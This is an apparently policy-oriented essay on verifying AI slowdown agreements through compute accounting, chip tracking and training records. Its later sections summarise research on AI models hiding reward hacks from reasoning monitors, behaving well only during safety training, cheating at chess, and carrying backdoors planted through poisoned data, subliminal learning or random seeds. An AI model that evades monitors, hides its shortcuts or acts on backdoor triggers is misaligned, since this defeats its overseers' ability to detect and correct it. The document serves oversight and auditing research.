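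One proposal is to publish the totals about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. A mislabelled project that used a tenth of the computing in this category would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, but one that used a hundredth would have only a 26 per cent chance. Even if the project appeared, a reader would have to recognise from the company's own description that it was mislabelled.

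Dean and Larsen list several ways the reports could go wrong, including executives lying or their staff hiding work from them. They are particularly worried that the company might benefit from work done on somebody else's chips, or might class capabilities research as something else. Either could happen without anyone openly deceiving the auditor.

Work on outside chips is easy to arrange because many developers already rent computing power. OpenAI, for example, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Contracts and payment records would give auditors an independent check, but even investors may not see them. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company's filing didn't show how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it hadn't yet filed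 its contracts to buy computing power from them.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published that August by the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Dean and Larsen's forecasting group), offers another solution to the classification problem. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing. A company that used this computing for capabilities research would pay for the research and then share the benefits with its competitors. This wouldn't work as well between A and B, because neither would want to publish the code it uses to test its models' ability to attack the other's networks.

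### How much the 6 per cent is worth

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities work would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. No company has yet tested this figure. They would like companies to make the disclosures under laws that punish false statements, first in the safety frameworks that California already requires and later in financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives check their companies' figures carefully.

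None of this puts the same pressure on a state, because A's government writes its own laws and could order its companies to falsify their logs. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside a company, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules, but an agreement between states would need stronger checks built on hardware, such as network taps. It also expects that the United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors than the US government would to choose them alone.

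Sharing the logs would show B's auditors much of what A most wants to protect, including code, datasets and customers' conversations. A could instead commit to the log database with a Merkle root and reveal randomly chosen entries only inside a sealed auditing room. B could then compare those entries with the traffic records from its network taps, which A's companies can't edit.

### Why companies might agree to it

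Lifland and colleagues proposed the disclosures as part of a wider argument about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. By November the idea was popular in Washington and San Francisco, but Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what it meant or how it would work.

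Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research. In their invented example, the limit cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), roughly estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. If the 6 per cent error is a share of all computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows.

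Other plans would slow development differently. One would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research until some months have passed. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The American think tank IFP proposes moving computing power and staff to other work only after automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold.

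Lifland argues that nearly all these plans need a verified account of computing power unless they switch the chips off. For example, to enforce a delay, auditors have to know that no hidden chips are running the newest model. This seems right, and it applies equally to an agreement between A and B.

Companies have so far committed to much less. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, which is different from auditing every chip-hour. The next day, Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, was still urging companies to take the simpler step of publishing how much compute they used to train each model.

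### Chips missing from the list

The calculation starts from a list of chips, and A may leave some out. The best evidence on how many chips can go missing comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap of 1.3 million chips, or 13 times the fleet in the example above. An auditor's 6 per cent error on known chips matters much less than this uncertainty.

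Epoch AI's final estimate combines two separate estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. For the second, it estimated the size of China's grey market from the number of sellers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

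The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips, with 25 per cent as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion. If investigators had found 300,000 chips, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent. This calculation is cruder than Epoch AI's, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate, which nobody can observe.

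Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* later estimated a running total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the analyst started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Investigators can also compare two records of the same goods. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Reporters also found that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can use such gaps to decide where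 to look, but the gaps don't prove where the chips went.

Shipping and purchase records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. It says these findings almost certainly understate the real volume. The cases show that chips can pass through several countries and companies before anyone notices.

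Smuggled chips won't necessarily stay hidden from B. The smugglers were avoiding American export controls, and a Chinese government that joined an agreement could find many of these chips and declare them. But it might not know about all of them, and it could claim not to know about any it chose not to declare.

### Checking where the chips are

Checking the serial numbers in a data centre against the list can fail if the inspected party has prepared for the visit. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that had labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that inspectors should test whether the machines work.

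Avellar and Grunewald also suggest recalling chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the selected chip to an inspection office. As with other random checks, about 300 requests would probably expose a loss of 1 per cent of A's registered chips.

In another method, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times its answer. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with its built-in secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the answer. Avellar and Grunewald expect a network of such servers to cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026, a US House of Representatives committee approved a bill that would require location checks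 for exported chips.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, finds that this method combined with physical inspections is the most feasible option. It would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. For example, the checks work only once the chip is installed and connected, so they can't detect theft during shipping.

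These methods were designed to show whether a chip had left the country where it was supposed to be, but A would probably hide its chips at home. It could then bring a recalled chip back from a secret site within 48 hours, and a location check accurate to a few hundred kilometres might not distinguish that site from a declared one. Chips that were never on the list wouldn't receive a request.

B would do better to track chips from where they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, the machines that manufacture them or the special memory they need. Inspectors at those companies' plants could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. This wouldn't find chips that A already had, and if A made its own chips, B would need inspectors in A's factories too.

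### Searching for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as sites get smaller. Using Epoch AI's data, they report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

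Satellites are good at finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

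Even the smallest site that satellites can reliably find may be too large for B's purposes. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take less than ten months to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that B couldn't be sure of finding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if A actively hid it. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

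B could also look for hidden data centres in electricity records, because chips in constant use draw a steady load day and night. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and the United States alone has at least 137 large ones of this last kind. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. These counts don't give a false-alarm rate for power monitoring, so B can't tell from them how many innocent sites it would have to visit for each hidden one it found. B would also need data from A's electricity companies, and A could alter the records.

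### Training spread over many sites

A might not need a large building. Newer methods let sites each train a copy of the model for a while and then combine their changes, so the sites exchange far less data than the chips in a single cluster do. Rahman modelled how far a developer could take this and concluded that a large network of small sites could exceed every compute threshold in current law, even over ordinary internet connections.

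Rahman estimates that spreading out the work of training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as using a single cluster. The cost rises steeply with more computation, reaching $3.8 billion in hardware for 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would find that unattractive, but a state might pay it for an important secret programme.

These figures go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Rahman's largest real example, a model with 73 billion weights, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ limit. The estimates for bigger runs come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while some of the simulated runs use thousands of sites. Rahman thinks the general conclusion is robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain.

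Spreading training across many sites is inefficient and so takes more chips. This makes an accurate chip register a better defence than a search for large buildings. Rahman recommends combining chip registers with short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A network of hundreds of sites also needs many people to run it, and any of them might report it. But Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak against states, and chip registers and inspections as only moderately effective.

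A could also hide a large training run on declared chips by splitting it into jobs that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* argues that cloud companies could probably detect this from information they already have. That would help B only if B could trust A's cloud companies or check their records.

### Fine-tuning fits inside the error

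All the training runs considered so far would create a new model, which takes a lot of computing power, but changing how an existing model behaves can take very little. An account of A's computing power therefore gives B a much better idea of how capable a secret model could be than of how A's models will behave.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, it is the only one that sets a numerical limit on training after pre-training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would use up the fine-tuning allowance in 42 minutes. In the earlier example, A couldn't explain 6 per cent of a year's computing, which would be 750 times the allowance.

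Harmful fine-tuning could also stay far below that limit. If A fine-tuned a model with 405 billion weights on 100 million tokens of attack code, the formula gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This fine-tuning takes about 1/156,000 of the computing that went into the original model, or some 170 hours on one H100. The 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, so B's account would have to be accurate to about one part in five million for B to detect the fine-tuning. B might notice larger programmes of reinforcement learning, which would leave a bigger gap in the account. But A could do this fine-tuning in under two hours on the hundred chips that fit in a 12-metre container.

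## Why a verified record leaves behaviour open

Suppose that A passes every check. It has accounted for all its computing power, every step of its record replays exactly, and inspectors in a sealed room have read every file. Liu and Sharma want a training certificate to give assurance that the declared data produced the model's weights with no undeclared updates. B now has that assurance, but it still has to work out what the model will do.

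With the complete transcript and enough chips, B could rebuild the model and test how it behaves. But B would learn only about the inputs it tried, and it would learn this from running the model rather than from reading the record. It would be far more useful if B's experts could read the data and objectives and predict how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. At present they could do this only roughly, and only for some kinds of training.

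### Different dispositions with the same score

A model with two weights shows the difficulty. It predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training data holds two examples:

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these examples perfectly. With weights (2, 0) the model uses only the first input, with (0, 2) only the second, and with (1, 1) both. All three have the same training score, but they predict 2, 0 and 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

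The full transcript determines which of the models A has. Because the two inputs are always equal, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. A run whose weights start at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one whose weights start at (0.6, 0) ends at (1.3, 0.7). Someone who reads only the data and the objective can't tell which run happened.

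The best-known example from a real system is a video-game agent that Langosco and others described in 2022. They trained it to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training. An inspector with a verified record of that training run would have found a reward for collecting coins, and might well have concluded that the agent would look for coins. A more careful inspector might have noticed that the coin never moved, but a language model's training data contains far too many such coincidences for anyone to list.

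Safety rules can be ambiguous in the same way. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which a model earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, and the model completes 90 per cent of tasks if it always breaks the rule and 60 per cent if it never does. If the monitor catches 20 per cent of violations and deducts 1 point for each, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 for obeying. If the monitor catches half of them, obeying earns more, but a model that can tell when the monitor will miss a violation can earn even more by breaking the rule only then.

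Baum adds that a model able to distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to respect the rules only during safety training. A's log would then contain thousands of safety exercises in which the model always behaved well. Baum's analysis of incentives shows what training can favour, but not how often this happens.

The usual reply is that the dispositions that fit are not all equally likely to result from training. In the two-weight model, the starting weights would normally be small random numbers. If both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, both final weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and an expert who knew this could predict the answer for the untested input to within 0.1. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models on a narrow fine-tuning task that makes them behave badly in general. They varied the learning schedule to look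 for a run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning also gave some indication of which questions it would later answer badly.

That result weakens the argument from equal scores, at least for one kind of fine-tuning. But it helps B less than it seems to, because the researchers had to train and test the models to learn how they would behave.

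### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

They studied emergent misalignment, an effect that Betley and others described and named in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned language models on data with one narrow flaw, such as computer code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly on topics unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the effect more strictly. Both the questions that prompt the bad behaviour and the content of the answers must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the model must not simply have become less competent.

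*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. An inspector who read that dataset would expect the model to give reckless investment tips, but the broader misalignment is harder to foresee. Other teams have since produced it with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data.

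*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), however, reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were generally more prone to it (correlation with size 0.67). Models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of the performance on the task. For models whose checkpoints the researchers couldn't get, a smaller step size removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment.

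The 70-billion-weight Llama model doesn't fit this pattern, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how a team trains and measures. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used the same procedure for eight models and 13 datasets. Models with the same score on the usual set of test questions still misbehaved in different ways, so B could forecast the score accurately and still be unsure how a model would behave.

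These limits are fairly good news for B. A's transcript contains the step size, the number of steps and the size of the model, which all affect the risk. An inspector could use them to distinguish a light fine-tuning run from an excessive one on the same data. But B would need to know roughly where the danger begins for a model like A's, and the published thresholds come from open models.

Reading the bulk of the data wouldn't settle how a model will behave either, because a late training stage with very little data can undo the effects of a huge, carefully chosen pre-training set. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data treated discussion of AI differently. One, for example, had seen extra text about well-behaved AI systems. These differences affected how the models tended to behave, which supports the view that data makes some dispositions more likely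 than others. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on three small harmful datasets, covering risky finance, bad medical advice and extreme sports. All four models became misaligned every time, and those that had started out better behaved gave answers about as extreme as the rest.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

An inspector can see that something is wrong with risky financial advice, but data that looks harmless can also change a model's behaviour. Cloud and others showed this in 2025 by telling a "teacher" model that it loved owls and having it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on those numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

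Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with several animals. The teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers, a filter removed anything that wasn't a number or a separator, and the student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions about its preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent.

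More than a taste for wolves can pass this way. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, reported two experiments that bear more closely on what B fears:

| What the teacher did | What the student did after training on the teacher's numbers |
|---|---|
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name | Did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, and for none with men's names |
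| Cheated in every game of chess against a computer program | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training |

The first of these is a backdoor, and neither the trigger nor the French appeared in the student's data. The backdoor also worked in 20.2 per cent of cases with women's names that the teacher had never seen in its own training. In the chess experiment, students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the cheating. The students in both experiments learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text.

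*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model turns each token into lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts these activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes owls a likelier answer and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers picks up a similar shift, which gives it the liking for owls. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They could also predict which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried on one model, adding the shift by hand did not change the model's stated preferences, and none of the four passed to the student.

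Traits mostly pass this way between copies of the same model, because different models represent ideas differently. Cloud's team saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher had answered a wide range of questions.

Nief and colleagues found two further conditions. The effect appeared under light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, but vanished when they trained all the weights, as Blank and colleagues also found. It also depended on the wording around the question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers had seen Qwen's standard opening instruction during training, and without that instruction the figure was 12.9 per cent. Nief's team concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile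 way to pass on behaviour. B may not be able to rely on that fragility, because Cloud's team got the effect reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains models.

Reinforcement learning can also pass traits from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote lists and a judge model with a hidden trait scored them. The student saw none of the judge's writing, but it picked up the trait from the scores. When the researchers removed the differences between one judge's scores and another's, the transfer stopped.

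Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so A's log could easily include text or scores from a model with an unknown history. B would then need a verified record for that model too, and for any model that taught it. Even with those records, B couldn't predict the new model's behaviour exactly. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), students sometimes develop a preference that resembles the teacher's without being the same. B might do better with the checkpoints, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying hidden traits from the change in a student's weights, without looking at the data.

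### A backdoor from a few hundred documents

Training documents can plant a backdoor in a model even if A lists every one of them in its log. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in documents designed to plant a backdoor. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the smallest. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data.

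If an average document has 1,000 tokens, 250 documents make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. Llama 3.1's training data was 60 times larger. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough in a dataset that size, but if they were, an inspector who read a million documents at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them.

B could use software to scan every document in a complete record, so it wouldn't have to rely on chance. A scan would work well against crude poison, such as one strange phrase that always comes before the same kind of text. It would work less well if B didn't know what the trigger looked like or what the backdoor was for. In the main experiments, the trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, and a scan for harmful content could miss the documents that taught it to do so.

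A might not know about the documents either. Anyone who publishes text on the web can try to get it into a developer's training data, so a third country could plant a backdoor in A's model while A kept an honest log. If B found the documents, it couldn't tell from the log who wrote them.

### Backdoors planted through random numbers

A trainer can plant a backdoor even with clean training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for models that learn from random features. The first layer of these models consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and controls only the random numbers.

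In outline, a typical feature is

cos(2π(g · x) + b)

where x is the input (a list of numbers), g is a list of random numbers of the same length, b is another random number, and g · x means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The trainer picks a secret list, s, and draws each g so that g · s is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. If the feature was cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81, it becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. All the features change sign together, so the model's answer flips from yes to no. Anyone who knows s can do this to almost any input.

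An inspector who doesn't know s sees only lists of numbers that look random. Even with the weights, the model's design and all the training data, telling these lists apart from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no feasible computation can solve.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, the method that proves who sent a message. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and changes its answer if so. Without the secret key, nobody can find such an input by testing. Someone who could read the model's code would have a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because the code must contain the signature check. Choi and colleagues cite this work as a reason for auditors to verify the training data and not only test the finished model.

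The scheme that computes the random seed from the dataset defends well against the random-feature attack if B supplies the scheme's extra random number. A then can't draw the first layer's numbers to fit a secret s it has already picked. It would have to search afterwards for an s that fits thousands of numbers it didn't choose, which is probably hopeless in a model with many more features than inputs.

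The seed doesn't stop A from putting the backdoor in the data or the code, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where random numbers also decide which attempts the model makes. The proof concerns random-feature models, and nobody has extended it to large language models, which matter most, so B doesn't know whether a similar attack on them is possible.

### How well anyone can forecast from the data

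In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked almost the same question as B. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Forecasters saw a description of the model and the data, then estimated the probability that fine-tuning would clearly increase a given misbehaviour.

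The main score is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that only read examples from the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. Models asked to predict the effect on themselves scored 0.45.

A more structured method reached 0.80. One AI model examined the whole dataset, and another rated how consistently and broadly the data pushed towards a particular misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model had shown it before training. The formula was fitted to results from weaker models and other datasets, so B could fit a similar formula using its own experiments and apply it to A's stronger model.

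On a balanced test, where misbehaviour had increased in half the cases, this method was right 69.7 per cent of the time. In the full test, misbehaviour increased in only about 22 per cent of cases. If the method recognises both kinds of case equally well, out of 1,000 such cases it would correctly flag about 153 and wrongly flag 236. It would clear the other 611, but misbehaviour would still increase in 67 of them (11 per cent). B could use such forecasts to decide which parts of A's record to examine first, but it would be rash to trust a model because its data had been cleared.

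The test conditions were also easy. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, the forecasters knew which misbehaviour to look for, and multiple-choice questions measured whether it had increased. When Chen and colleagues used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the models did better on those questions in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The tests didn't cover reinforcement learning.

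### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented Google's safety work on its new model in October 2026, describes a case from reinforcement learning. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer. In training they sometimes find a shortcut, known as a reward hack, that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Developers try to penalise shortcuts, but Google doesn't apply such penalties to the reasoning, because a model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts while still taking them if its reasoning is penalised.

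In one run the penalty reached the reasoning by accident. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). At the start of training, the model took 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end 36.4 per cent. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who judged by the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The first run was small and was not part of the training of Argon or any other released model.

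Suppose A had made the same mistake in a large run and B held the log. From a summary of the objectives, B would have learned that A penalised shortcuts, and would probably have been pleased. B could have learned more from the code, which determines what the penalty applies to. An expert who found the error could have predicted that the model would become less open about its shortcuts, but could hardly have predicted the figure of 36.4 per cent. The expert would first have had to find the error among all of A's training code, and Google's engineers missed it in code they knew far better than B's expert would know A's.

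B could also have measured the effect, because a reinforcement learning log contains the model's attempts and the reasoning it wrote for each. Google found the problem by analysing a run it had already done. For this purpose, a reinforcement learning log is much more useful to B than a pre-training log, which contains other people's text and almost nothing the model did.

Removing that mistake doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models were trained with a penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The models still took shortcuts, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, which the researchers hadn't expected. Without the penalty, the models misbehaved more on other tests. The penalty is a common setting, so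 an inspector who saw it in A's log would have had little reason to connect it with dishonest reasoning.

Researchers are only beginning to quantify such effects. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research published on December 3, 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The team says qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion. If the method works on frontier runs, B's experts could apply it to A's logged attempts and scores to see which traits the training had been strengthening, but they would first have to decide which traits to measure.

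## What an inspector can learn from a verified record

B's inspectors can read the training data for clues about how A's model will behave, test the model to check those clues, and then return to the data to find out where a behaviour came from. Researchers have practised this kind of investigation since 2025, mostly on models they had deliberately given a hidden trait.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

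In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and conceal this. The model learned a more general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even in ways it had never been rewarded for.

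Four teams that knew nothing about this training then looked for anything wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the aim. They found it by reading concepts from the model's internal activity, by tricking it out of its usual role, and by searching the data, where they found the invented documents. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

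This is encouraging for B, but four teams are a small sample, and the winners had both weights and data, so the game can't show which mattered more. Searching the data also worked unusually well because the documents openly described the flaws, which a state with something to hide would try to avoid.

AI agents later played the same game. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone won 13 per cent of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 per cent. The most important tools were again those for reading the model's internal activity and searching the training data by meaning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

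### Data, weights or conversation

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, compared different kinds of access more directly. They fine-tuned models in eight harmful ways and five harmless ones. In each harmful dataset, every single example looked innocent. An AI auditor then rated how dangerous each model was, with the cut-off set so that 1 per cent of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm:

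| What the auditor could use | Share of audits that detected harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, conversation and a safety test adapted to clues in the data | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and running code | 56.2% |

One of the attacks shows why the data helps so much. The attacker had fine-tuned a model to answer dangerous requests only if they were written in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask both the original model and the fine-tuned one how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered. Without the data, an auditor would have had to guess that there was a cipher.

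The exact figures are unreliable because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models. The permitted false-alarm rate of 1 per cent therefore meant a single false alarm. When they allowed none, detection with all the tools fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested what an auditor can do without the training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, with ten guesses per run. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was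 22.2 per cent, and no tool did much better than chatting. Similarly, when Anthropic had AI agents judge which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, agents with tools for reading internal activity did no better than those that only read the conversation.

In one case the agents recovered a trace of the missing data. A model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agents rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When they made the model write the user's side of a conversation, its text included users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agents identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An inspector with A's record could have read the original conversations instead.

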